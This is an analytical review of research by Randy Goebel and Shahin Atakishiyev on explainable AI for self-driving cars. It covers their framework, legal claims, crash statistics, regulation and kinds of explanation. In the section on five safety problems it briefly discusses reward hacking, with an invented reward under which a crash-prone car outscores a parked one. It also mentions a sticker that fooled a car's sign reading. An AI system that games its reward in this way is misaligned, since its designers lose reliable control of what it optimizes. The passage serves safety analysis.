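# Randy Goebel and Shahin Atakishiyev on explainable AI for autonomous driving

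## The papers and their case for cars that explain themselves

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that let people understand why an AI system produced a given output. An autonomous vehicle (AV) senses its surroundings and drives itself for some or all of a trip. Since 2021 Randy Goebel and Shahin Atakishiyev, two computer scientists who worked together at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, have argued that AVs need XAI. They believe people are entitled to know why an AV makes the decisions it does on a public road.

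Goebel is a professor of computing science and a co-founder of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). The University of Alberta lists among Goebel's earlier subjects abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to a hypothesis that would explain it, and belief revision. In 2017 Goebel and H. K. B. Babiker published two papers on explaining the outputs of image classifiers. Atakishiyev wrote a doctoral thesis under Goebel, finished it in September 2024, stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow and now works at Huawei Technologies Canada, according to Atakishiyev's own web page. The same page has the full list of papers. Those on driving are:

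- Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, proposed a framework that joins a driving controller, a regulator's check and an explanation component. This framework chapter appeared in a book in 2023.
- Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed the field. The journal IEEE Access published a much revised version of the survey in July 2024.
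- *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) is a conference paper on answering written questions about what a car is doing.
- *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) is a conference paper on how a car should inform the people inside it.
- Atakishiyev's thesis, *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), draws these strands together.
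- Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, asked what explanations do for safety. IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems published this safety paper in 2025.
- *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* is a 2026 preprint by M. S. H. Azad and others, Atakishiyev and Goebel among them.

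Mohammad Salameh, who co-wrote most of these, is a principal researcher at Huawei Technologies Canada. Hengshuai Yao, a co-author of the framework chapter and the survey, worked at Alberta and later at Sony AI. In both works, the authors thank Amii, their university department, Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and Azerbaijan's science ministry for support. They list no funding from Huawei, though Goebel chairs the steering committee of the university's joint research program with the company.

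### Why newer driving software is harder to explain

The papers respond to a change in how engineers build driving software. The older approach, modular driving, has four stages. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to find the road and the objects on it. Localization works out where the car is, usually by satellite. Planning picks a route and a maneuver, and control turns that choice into steering and braking. If such a car fails to stop for a pedestrian, an engineer can check each stage to find out whether perception missed the person or planning chose badly. The drawback is that mistakes in one stage pass into the next and add up.

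End-to-end driving replaces the stages with one learned model that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a neural network that learned in 1988 to follow a road using camera images and a laser range finder. Training tunes the whole system toward good driving, and no information is lost between stages. But engineers no longer have a list of detected objects to check between the camera image and the steering command, only the network's internal numbers.

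In the safety paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues report that the automotive community generally calls this the safety-explainability trade-off, in which the modular car is easier to explain but the end-to-end car performs better. The claim about safety rests on how the cars are designed, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of crash records. The trade-off also may not be necessary. In the survey, the authors side with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that a model built to be understandable can sometimes match the accuracy of an opaque one. Their examples come from classifying handwritten digits, clothing, cars and birds, which are quite different tasks from driving through a city. Some newer systems also keep separate modules but train them together, with planning as the goal, so the two designs are less distinct than the trade-off suggests.

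SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, a human does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the car assists a driver who remains responsible. At Level 3, the car does most of the driving under certain conditions. At Level 4, it does all the driving within a fixed area, and at Level 5, it can drive anywhere without help.

These levels matter for reading the papers' evidence about crashes. In the framework chapter, Atakishiyev and colleagues write that vehicles "even at Level 3" have caused deaths and severe injuries. But one of the crash reports they cite, on a collision in Mountain View, California, concerns a car with "partial driving automation", which is Level 2. In the chapter they attribute the recent accidents mainly to people misusing semi-autonomous functions, but in the survey they attribute them mainly to the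 cars' "opaque and inappropriate decision-making". These are different problems. A driver who relies too much on a Level 2 system needs to know what the system cannot do, and giving a reason for each lane change teaches that only indirectly.

### Four perspectives and a list of benefits

The survey argues the need for explanation from four perspectives. The psychological perspective starts with crashes and the fear they cause. The sociotechnical perspective holds that designers should build autonomous vehicles around the needs and expectations of their users. In the philosophical perspective, an explanation gives information about the causal history of an action. The legal perspective turns these concerns into rules that manufacturers must follow, with European data protection law as the main example.

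The survey gives each perspective about a sentence, and they do not all support the same demand. A calm, plausible message on a screen might satisfy a worried passenger. The philosophical perspective sets a much stricter standard. If explaining an action means giving its causes, then a plausible message that misreports them is not an explanation. This requirement, called faithfulness, creates most of the technical difficulty in the field.

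The authors then list four benefits they expect. The first is human-centered design. Asking users what they want, and giving them suitable displays, sounds or lights, should make AVs more acceptable. The second is trust, and the third is traceability. A car could keep an action-explanation log, recording each action and the reason for it, for auditors to read after a trip. The last is transparency and accountability, which the authors expect to follow once people trust the system. That order is odd, since people should presumably be able to inspect a system and hold someone responsible for it before they trust it.

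Their example of accountability also supports their case less than it appears to. They welcome Mercedes-Benz's announcement that it will take legal responsibility for accidents involving its self-driving systems. That is a real step, but a company can accept liability for crashes whether or not its software can explain them. Explanations may still help to establish what happened, which is the better argument for the log.

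### Does European law require the explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has been in effect since May 2018. Atakishiyev and colleagues say it requires a "right to an explanation", and their framework chapter adds that current and future AVs must comply. This is the most specific legal claim in their case, and it should be read with some care.

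Under Article 15(1)(h), quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Europe's Highest Court Compels Disclosure of Automated Decision Making Procedures and Principles*, people may ask an organization that processes their personal data whether it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the organization makes such decisions, people are entitled to "meaningful information" about the logic involved. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this entitled people to reasons for a particular decision or only to a general description of the system.

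The EU's highest court has since largely supported a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Its press release *Automated credit assessment* describes a case decided on 27 February 2025, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit standing too low. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand the decision and challenge it. Providing the algorithm is not enough, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets*, though where a company has profiled someone, it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. The law firm CMS adds that the explanation serves a person's rights under Article 22(3) to human intervention and to contest the decision. The court ruled on the right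 of access again in March 2026. According to E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages*, an organization may in exceptional cases refuse even a first request as abusive, but a breach of the right can by itself give rise to damages.

So a right to explanation exists, and the authors were closer to the truth on that point than their critics might have admitted in 2021. It is less clear whether the right covers driving. A credit score is a judgment about a particular person, made from that person's data, while a decision to brake is usually a judgment about the road. Perhaps a pedestrian whom a car filmed and then hit could argue that the car had processed personal data and made a decision with a very significant effect. Neither ruling settles that question, and the authors do not make the argument in their discussion of the GDPR. Even if the pedestrian won, the remedy would be an answer on request, after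 the event. Article 15 does not require a car to explain itself to its passengers as it drives.

### The figures for accidents and lives

The survey opens by claiming that nearly 94% of road accidents "are due to human errors". The source is *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a short statistical note from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Investigators studied 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally gave each one a single "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases. The agency adds that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

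Because the count gives each crash only one reason, it leaves out a badly designed junction whenever a driver also misjudged a gap there. Investigators also inferred vehicle faults mostly from looking at the outside of the car, so they would have missed many internal ones. About 41% of the driver-related reasons were failures of recognition and 33% were poor decisions, such as wrong assumptions about what others would do. Software can make both kinds of mistake. The survey's list of human mistakes also includes jaywalking by pedestrians, which driverless cars will still encounter.

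Many others have made the same error, including Elaine Chao when she was US transportation secretary, according to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020). Visual Expert reports that NHTSA's own website once attributed 94% of serious crashes to human error.

The figures for lives saved are worse. The framework chapter gives a figure of about 585,000 lives saved by AVs per year between 2035 and 2045, "just in the USA". NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, about a sixteenth of that number.

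In the survey, the claim becomes more than half a million lives saved from 2035 through 2045, still only in the USA. This is closer to realistic, but still impossible at anything like current death rates. The worst year since 2014 was 2021, with 43,230 deaths. If all eleven years were that bad and AVs prevented every road death in the country, they would save only about 476,000 lives.

Both versions go back to *Accelerating the Future* (Lanctot, 2017), an Intel-sponsored report that gives 585,000 as the worldwide total for the decade. Lanctot starts from 1.3 million road deaths a year worldwide, cites the same 94% figure, and assumes that AVs will avoid 5% of accidents. Five percent of 1.3 million is 65,000, and 585,000 is nine years of that. Lanctot calls the 5% assumption conservative, but it is not based on any study of AVs. Applied to US deaths in 2025, the 5% rate gives about 1,800 lives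 a year.

The survey also omits the geographic scope of its other figure from this report, 250 million hours of commuting time saved per year. Lanctot estimated a saving of 5 million hours for Shanghai and multiplied it by 50 to cover the world's 50 most congested markets.

This weakens the case for explanation less than one might fear, since people might still be owed reasons for what a car does even if it saved no lives. But the authors also argue that explanations win public acceptance, acceptance leads to deployment, and deployment saves lives. The number of lives that argument can promise to save is now much smaller, and its first step depends on how explanations affect trust.

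### Should explanations raise trust?

Atakishiyev and colleagues think that AVs need trust and that explanations build it. They quote the machine learning researcher Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who said that people will not use a model they do not trust. They also cite an experiment by Daniel Holliday and colleagues in which explanations significantly increased users' trust in an intelligent system. They warn that repeated failures without faithful explanations can do damage that is hard to repair. The experiment is their best evidence, though it concerned intelligent systems in general and not cars. Ribeiro's remark does not show whether explaining a model would change the minds of people who distrust it.

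More trust is only good if the car is reliable, because a passenger who trusts an unreliable car is in more danger than one who watches it closely. The alternative aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the car's actual reliability. In the Intel report, by contrast, Lanctot expects consumers to come to accept as fact that AVs are "100 percent safe", a belief that no good explanation would support.

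Some of the best support for the calibrated view comes from Goebel and Atakishiyev's own papers. In one example in the survey, the car's display shows no one crossing ahead while a person is crossing. The passenger notices and presses the stop button. The display helped by making the passenger trust the car less. Goebel and Atakishiyev also warn that too much information can overload people, and they found in their own experiments that a model can give a wrong explanation when asked a misleading question. In the safety paper, they explicitly argue that explanations are valuable for analyzing safety as well as for public trust.

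Their considered position is better than the slogan that explanations build trust, but the evidence they offer does not yet support it. Holliday's experiment, as they report it, found that trust went up. Testing the stop-button example would require putting people in cars that sometimes make mistakes, with and without explanations, and seeing whether they catch the errors.

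## A framework joining controller, regulator and explanation

The display and the stop button are part of a larger design that Atakishiyev and colleagues propose in the framework chapter. The design has a controller, a compliance component (the regulator's check) and an explanation component. The survey repeats the design in more detail. The controller and the compliance component each have a short formula, but the explanation component has none.

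### The controller

Let E = {e₁, e₂, …, eₙ} be the environments a car may meet, and A = {a₁, a₂, …, aₙ} the actions it can take. The list of actions is finite and simple. "Turn right" and "accelerate" are on it, but the authors leave combinations such as slowing down while turning right for later. A controller is a function

C: E → A

that takes a sensed environment and returns an action. The authors call it an end-to-end controller, or eeC, if it is a total function, meaning that it assigns a relevant action to every e in E.

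Requiring the controller to be a total function rules out one that returns nothing when a horse walks onto the motorway, which would be dangerous, but it rules out little else. If C(e) = stop for every e, then every environment has an action, so a car that never leaves its parking space has a total function for a controller. So does a car that accelerates whatever is in front of it. Only the word "relevant" might exclude these controllers, and the authors do not define it.

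The definition also doesn't distinguish end-to-end driving from modular driving. A modular car returns an action for every environment too, and the chapter allows engineers to build the model by hand. The two designs differ in what happens between input and output, which C: E → A does not describe. This is a serious omission in a framework about explanation, because those intermediate steps are what need explaining.

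A car can also misread the road. In the safety paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company McAfee put a small black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and sped up. A definition of a good controller would have to distinguish actions that are relevant to the actual road from those that, like this acceleration, are relevant only to the car's reading of it.

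### The regulator and the missing formula

The compliance component, srC, is

srC = f(eeC, A)

where f stands for whatever a regulator does to check the controller and its actions. The authors do not specify whether f returns a pass or a fail, a score or a list of defects. They also do not specify which environments the regulator should test, or how much a rare but deadly one should count.

The framework chapter is more definite in its prose, which takes seven duties from the engineer Andreas Reschka. The car must not hit anything, break the speed limit, block traffic or get in the way of an emergency vehicle. It must also watch for other drivers running red lights, know the limits of its own abilities, and be ready to hand over to a backup driver. The duty not to block traffic rules out the car that always stops, at least if it stops in a lane.

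According to the paper, srC should "guarantee" these duties, but an examiner can only refuse a licence, not guarantee how anyone will drive afterwards. A safety monitor inside the car that overrules dangerous actions as they come up might get closer. But a monitor would need to check one action in one environment at a time, while f takes the whole controller. The formula therefore fits an examiner, although some of the paper's prose fits a monitor.

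For the explanation component, the simplest formula would be a function X(C, e, a) that takes the controller, the environment and the chosen action, and returns a reason. That reason would have to match what actually made C choose a. Otherwise X could return "for safety" every time and be as useless as the car that always stops. In the framework, explanations are meant to correspond to both eeC and srC, but they are not among the inputs of f, so a car that never explained anything could satisfy the compliance formula.

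In the survey, Atakishiyev and colleagues define explainable autonomous driving as driving that is acceptably safe, gives timely explanations in critical situations and obeys all traffic rules. This definition combines explainability with safety and legal compliance, which are separate properties. If a car must be safe to count as explainable, nobody can use the definition to ask whether explanations make cars safer.

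### Driving school, road test and the 90% example

The survey describes two ways to confirm compliance. One is simulation, in which the regulator runs the software through selected situations and judges what it does. The survey calls this a "driving school" for the car. It also notes that the result is only as good as the simulator's accuracy and coverage, that the process can be expensive, and that people may not agree on what to simulate.

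They call the other way verification, and trace it to the long history of proving software correct. But they describe a road test, in which real cars with real sensors are driven on real roads to see whether they pass the safety checks. Unlike a proof, which covers every case that meets its assumptions, a road test covers only the cases that happen to come up. Both are useful, but a regulator who mistook a road test for a proof would be far too confident.

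Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) fill in some of the detail, and each covers a different kind of problem a car might have with a speed sign. ISO 26262, on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, applies if a fault in the camera's electronics makes the car miss the sign. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, applies if the camera works properly but mud has made a 3 look like an 8, an example from the survey. If someone has altered the sign on purpose, the survey cites ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity.

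Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, follows a V-shaped plan that matches each stage of design with a stage of testing. Learned software fits this plan badly, for reasons that the safety paper takes from Rick Salay and colleagues. Training twice on the same data can produce different behavior. The training data may leave out dangerous situations, and the measured error rate may not hold on the road. Engineers also cannot easily interpret the model, which is the only one of these problems that explanation methods address directly.

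The framework chapter claims that ISO 26262 requires a self-driving car to provide intelligible, evidence-based rationales for the safety of its decisions. The survey more cautiously describes a safety certification with evidence-based rationales, which is closer to how the standard works. Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer argues with evidence that its design is safe, but the standard does not require the car to explain individual decisions, such as a left turn.

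As an example of a threshold, the authors suggest that a regulator might require a controller to comply in at least 90% of N safety tests. But a controller could meet this threshold and still fail every test of one kind. If N were 200 and 20 of the tests were at red lights, a car that ran every red light but passed the other 180 tests would score exactly 90%.

The regulator could demand 90% in each category instead, but that would still let a car run two red lights in 20. Even a perfect score would not rule out a dangerous car, because one that runs one red light in seven would pass 20 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. The framework also requires the car to meet ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 and pass "critical checkpoints", so some tests are probably compulsory. The paper does not name those tests, which would matter much more than the 90% threshold.

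### Five safety problems and a safe stop

Software can pass its tests and still have learned the wrong thing. For this the survey turns to a list of five problems in AI safety that Dario Amodei and colleagues drew up in 2016, and Atakishiyev and colleagues give each one a driving example:

- Negative side effects are harms outside the task. A car may drive safely itself while its maneuver leads two other vehicles to collide. The authors point to a method called SymCoDrive, which trains cars to take account of human drivers around them.
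- Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The authors worry about a car that adjusts its reward in quiet surroundings and carries it over to busy ones.
- Scalable oversight is the problem of judging a system when people cannot check everything it does. The example is a crash that nobody sees. One proposed remedy lets the system learn from rewards on only a small share of its trips.
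- Safe exploration concerns the risks of trying something new. A car leaves a traffic jam for another road, which turns out to have dangerous potholes.
- Distributional shift is a difference between training and use. A car that drives well in simulation may drive badly on a real road.

Some of these examples fit poorly. The reward-hacking case is mostly distributional shift, and the potholes are an ordinary problem of choosing a route with poor information. A better illustration of reward hacking follows from work by Bradley Knox and colleagues, which the survey cites for its eight checks for badly designed rewards. One check concerns how much risk a reward makes acceptable. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 1,000 for a crash. A car that crashes every 2,000 kilometres comes out 1,000 points ahead of one that stays parked. The car is working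 as designed, but the designers have set the penalty for a crash too low. They could find that out by reading the reward function, without an explanation of any single action.

Distributional shift is the most awkward of the five for the framework itself because it is a reason to distrust the driving school. The survey mentions a method by Angelos Filos and colleagues that detects high uncertainty about a safe action and requests help from an expert driver. This is reasonable if an expert is available, but a robotaxi with nobody inside will need a different method.

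The authors add a fail-safe ability to the list. If the system malfunctions or the weather gets too bad, the car should pause its trip, much as a tired driver takes "a short rest". The safety paper describes this as bringing the car to a safe stop when its main functions fail and there is no backup driver.

It is a sensible addition, but it depends on the system detecting its own failure. The car that read a 35 mph sign as 85 gave no indication of uncertainty. Stopping at the roadside is usually safe, but stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing is not, and a stopped car may break the duty not to block traffic. A regulator therefore has to test when and where the car stops, as well as whether it can stop.

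### Who was at fault?

The framework chapter applies the design to an imagined crash. A self-driving car and a human-driven car collide while both are turning left at a four-way intersection without signals. At that moment, tₙ, the self-driving car has stored its action, a reason for it and a figure for the remaining risk. Investigators use this record to work out which car made the wrong move.

Atakishiyev and colleagues call this a validation of the framework, but it only describes how the framework would help if it worked. They concede at the end of the chapter that its contributions are "mainly theoretical". The example also doesn't address the fact that the entry comes from one of the two parties to the crash. To decide who should have given way, investigators need to know when each car arrived and how fast it was going, so they would want the sensor data.

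The chapter also claims that the framework would narrow three gaps that Simon Burton and colleagues identified in 2020. A responsibility gap arises when nobody can settle whether a person or the system was responsible for an accident. A liability gap concerns who compensates the injured. A semantic gap arises when designers lack a full specification of what the system should do. Burton and colleagues trace all three to complicated surroundings and systems, and to people handing decisions over to machines.

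A record of reasons could help assign responsibility by showing what the car did and why. Goebel and Atakishiyev think liability then follows, but that depends on the law. A legislature can make the manufacturer pay whatever the cause, and a manufacturer such as Mercedes-Benz can offer to. The semantic gap is harder to close. A log may show that a car edges forward at crossings, but engineers cannot call this a fault until someone has decided how a car should behave there.

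### The Molly problem

The safety paper takes up a harder case, the "Molly problem", in which a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no witnesses. The question is what should happen next. ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich devised the problem for a group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. According to ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), they deliberately left out the details of the crash so that people would think about the many ways it could have happened.

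Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the investigation into three phases. Before the impact, did the car obey the traffic rules, detect Molly and brake? At the impact, did it register that it had hit a person, and stop? Afterwards, did it report the crash and alert the emergency services?

They also report a survey of 296 people aged 18 to 73, of whom 97% expected the software to be aware of the collision and 94% expected it to stop. The share who expected a hazard signal to other road users is 94% in the paper's text and 97% in its table. The table is right, as slides by the chair of the ITU group (Balcombe, 2022) give 97% for the hazard signal and 94% for alerting emergency services.

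The slip is trivial. A more important problem is the authors' inference that most people hold the self-driving car more responsible for such accidents. The questions they report concern what a car should do once it has hit someone, and a person can expect a car to stop without thinking it caused the crash. The sample is also a weak guide to public opinion. According to AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*, the organizers circulated the survey before a panel at a UN summit on AI, and 75% of respondents favored traveling in autonomous vehicles.

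The answers about data are more useful here. Balcombe reports that 98% expected the car to recall its speed at the collision, 96% whether it had detected Molly, and 91% whether it had detected her as a human. About 88% wanted similar records for near misses, and 73% would ban software that could not recall such things. ITU describes a related study in which participants' willingness to pay for proper behavior after a crash fell well short of their stated preference for it, which suggests that people may not pay for this themselves and regulators might have to require it.

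### Does a log of reasons add anything to a recorder?

The safety paper says that in a case like Molly's, "only" an accurate action-explanation log seems able to help investigators. But all the questions in its three phases are about whether something happened. Investigators could answer most of them from recorded sensor data and driving commands, which would show the car's speed, whether it braked and whether it stopped.

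The question about detection needs more, because it concerns how the software interpreted the scene. In 2018, in a real crash somewhat like Molly's, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Investigators learned this from the software's stored classifications, without needing an explanation generated by the car. But an end-to-end car may have no list of detected objects to store, so a log of reasons would add the most there.

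How much an explanation adds depends on where its reasons come from. If the car derives them from the same internal values that produced the action, they are new evidence. If a separate language model generates a plausible explanation from the video, investigators get a second opinion about the video, which they could have formed themselves. They could also rerun the recorded data through the same software, changing one thing at a time to see whether the action changes. That takes longer than reading an explanation and needs the manufacturer's cooperation, but it tests the controller directly.

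A log entry can be false about the road and still be very helpful to an engineer, as "Speed limit shows 85 mph, accelerating" would be if it correctly reports the car's reading. Entries that misreport the car itself are dangerous. Suppose the log at the four-way intersection records that the car went because the other driver had stopped, when the car never detected the other driver. Investigators may then blame the wrong person, and engineers may leave the fault in place. Goebel and Atakishiyev's own experiments produced confident wrong answers of this sort, so a log should accompany the raw data and never replace it.

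### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, to suit countries with different approval systems. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US have endorsed them, a UN official told Xinhua (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

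The rules center on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on their cars' performance in service. The cars must carry a data storage system. A UN meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

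This is quite different from a 90% threshold, but closer to the rest of what the authors wanted from srC. It includes their driving school and road test, and adds monitoring after sale. But the main requirements concern evidence about the system and records of its behavior, and do not include a reason for each action.

British, EU and US rules follow much the same pattern, and none is built on explanations from the car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on careful and competent human drivers and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. It also makes an authorized company answerable for how the car drives, which deals with much of the responsibility gap by settling in advance who is responsible. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles call for safety management, data recording and reports on vehicles in service. In the US, manufacturers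 certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards, and since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes.

The safety case may still give companies a reason to use explanation methods. A company that cannot inspect its model must base its safety argument almost entirely on test results, and methods that show what the model responds to could strengthen that argument. Data recording requirements may also create some pressure. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed changes to the draft's recording provisions on "detected objects", as listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). If regulators require a record of what the car detected, the makers of end-to-end cars will have to build software that can supply one.

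## Kinds of explanation, their timing and the research agenda

Researchers have many ways to extract information about decisions from driving software. In their survey, Atakishiyev and colleagues sort these methods into six families, which differ in their inputs, their outputs and the people they help.

### Six families of explanation

Vision-based methods explain how a network turns a camera image into a driving command, usually with a heat map that colors the parts of the image that most influenced the command. In 2017, Jinkyu Kim and John Canny made heat maps for a network that turns images into steering angles. Because a heat map can highlight regions that make no difference, they added a filter that keeps only those that affect the steering. Even with the filter, a bright patch over a traffic light shows that the light mattered, but not whether the network treated it as red or green.

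Other vision-based methods change the image and run the network again. Li and colleagues removed a pedestrian from a street scene, and the network's command changed from "Stop" to "Go". This counterfactual explanation is better evidence than a heat map because it tests the cause directly. But if the edited image looks unlike anything in the training data, the editing itself may have changed the command.

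The second family covers cars trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a system for the results of its actions, or by imitation learning, which trains it to copy human drivers. These methods use the car's sensor data to produce something readable alongside the action. In 2021 Chen and colleagues built a system that took camera and laser images in a simulator and produced both a command and a bird's-eye map of the scene. It outperformed the four standard RL methods they compared it with. If a vehicle is missing from the map, an engineer knows where to start looking for a fault.

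A decision tree runs measurements such as speed and distance through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the path through those tests explains the answer it reaches. Brewitt and colleagues used trees to infer where vehicles were heading, and could check the trees with a program that tests logical statements. Trees suit measurements better than raw images, because a test on one pixel means little to a person.

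Logic-based methods derive conclusions from facts about a scene and a set of written rules, in steps that people can follow. Suchan and colleagues used abduction, one of Goebel's earlier subjects, to interpret scenes where one object hides another. If a cyclist disappears behind a van, for example, the best hypothesis is that the cyclist is still there. The survey lists only four studies of this kind.

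In user studies, researchers put people in real or simulated trips to find out what they want to know. Wiegand and colleagues identified 17 situations in which a self-driving car behaves unexpectedly, and had 26 people experience them in a simulator. This work is valuable for studying explanations, but it doesn't provide a way to produce them.

Finally, language and vision-language models take images or video, often with a written question, and respond in sentences. LINGO-1, from the British company Wayve, comments on the driving as it happens. In September 2023 it reportedly scored about 60% of human performance, a figure now only of historical interest.

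The six families overlap. "Vision" describes an input, "reinforcement learning" a way of training and "decision tree" a type of model, so one study can belong to several families. The survey lists work by Mankodiya and colleagues under both vision and decision trees. It also has a copying error that gives a 2019 study of imitation learning the description of a 2024 study on a different topic.

### What the survey adds to its rivals

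Atakishiyev and colleagues compare their survey with three others. Omeiza and colleagues (2021) concentrated on modular driving and on who needs explanations. Zablocki and colleagues (2022) covered end-to-end driving from camera images. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, covered both designs. Atakishiyev and colleagues claim to add the timing of explanations, emerging methods and a taxonomy of methods, which all three earlier surveys lack.

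The claim about timing is overstated. The survey credits Zablocki and colleagues with asking when a car should deliver explanations, but then marks timing as missing from their review. Kuznietsov and colleagues also describe that review as covering the question. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) included timely explanations in their research roadmap in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a few months before the survey appeared in print. The survey does add detail, especially on how much warning a driver needs.

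The survey is also not the only one with a taxonomy. Kuznietsov and colleagues sort methods into five kinds by what they do for safety: models that are interpretable by design, simpler models that stand in for opaque ones, monitors, auxiliary explanations and validation methods. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues sort the literature by the task that needs explaining, the information to give and the way to communicate it. The survey's taxonomy is new only in sorting mostly by algorithm. This is more convenient for researchers than for safety engineers, who need to know what a method is for.

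The claim about emerging methods is much stronger, because all the language-model studies the survey lists date from 2023 or 2024, after Omeiza and Zablocki had published.

Kuznietsov and colleagues criticize the survey for not describing its literature search well enough for anyone to repeat it, and for not showing how particular techniques would fit into its framework. Both criticisms still apply to the published version. It gives no search terms or rules for including a study, so readers can't tell what it missed.

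### Recipients, and the parts of an explanation

The survey divides the recipients of explanations into four groups: road users, developers, regulators and insurers, and car company executives. An engineer looking for a fault needs much more detail than a passenger, who may be satisfied with one sentence.

The survey's own tables show how unevenly research serves these groups. All 18 studies on reinforcement and imitation learning are for developers. Many other studies are for "all groups", but none in any family is specifically for regulators, insurers or executives. That is a large gap in a case that depends so much on regulation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper from the group, classes regulators with the general public, as people who need explanations without deep technical information, but an inspector reviewing a manufacturer's safety case would need much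 more technical detail.

The framework had no formula for its explanation component, but there is one for the explanation itself. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles*, define it as

I = (s, a, f, t)

where s is the traffic scene, a the action, f the factor that caused the action and t the time of delivery. Suppose a car turns right at a green light. Then s is the junction, a is "turn right", f is the green light and t might be two seconds before the turn. The passenger hears, "Turning right because the light is green."

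This is a sensible checklist, but the example shows a problem with having a single cause. The green light explains why the car didn't wait, but not why it turned right instead of going straight on, which depends on the route. So the right f depends on what the passenger wants to know. The formula also has no place for the recipient or the medium, although the same paper treats "whom" and "how" as basic questions, and it doesn't ensure that f actually caused the action.

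The paper then distinguishes three kinds of explanation:

- Descriptive explanations give information and expect no response. Waymo's cars, for example, have a sign on the roof that tells drivers behind that the car is yielding to pedestrians.
- Reactive explanations ask a person to act. The main example is a takeover request, in which the car calls on the human driver to take control.
- Inquisitive explanations answer a person's questions, including questions with a false premise.

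Atakishiyev and colleagues think people in the car mostly need to know what it is doing and why, and have less need to know what it would do if the scene changed. That is probably right for descriptive messages, but someone deciding whether to take over needs a forecast. "Slowing for roadworks" is less useful to that person than "I will not be able to steer through these roadworks."

### When should the car speak?

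User studies by Koo and colleagues and by Haspiel and colleagues found that people prefer an explanation before the car acts. The explanation is useful after the car has chosen an action and before it starts, an interval that could be several seconds for a lane change but is almost zero for an emergency stop. The papers sometimes describe the timing as before the action "is decided", which can't be quite right, since there would be no decision to explain yet.

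In the safety paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues propose a scale of delivery times. Messages about a sudden obstacle should arrive within milliseconds, and messages about what the car has detected within seconds. Explanations of route changes can take seconds to minutes, and analysis after the trip has no time limit. The scale is reasonable except at the fast end. They suggest that a message there might help a backup driver take over, but nobody can take control in milliseconds, so the message could only explain why the car has just braked.

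Koo and colleagues found that constant explanation could overload and distract drivers in semi-autonomous cars. In tests on real roads, Kim and colleagues found that passengers wanted explanations in risky situations, not all the time. The survey therefore favors giving explanations only when conditions are critical.

But the car must first recognize that a situation is critical. A car that has missed a pedestrian will classify the road ahead as clear and stay silent, exactly when its passenger most needs to know what it has detected. A quiet display that is always on, with sound only for emergencies, might be a better compromise. It would also fit the findings of Schneider and colleagues, who tested light, sound, text, vibration and pictures of detected objects. Their participants liked light and pictures when the car had time to plan, and light and sound when it had to react. They found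 sound disturbing in the long run. They were also dissatisfied with text, yet the field has since moved heavily toward written explanations.

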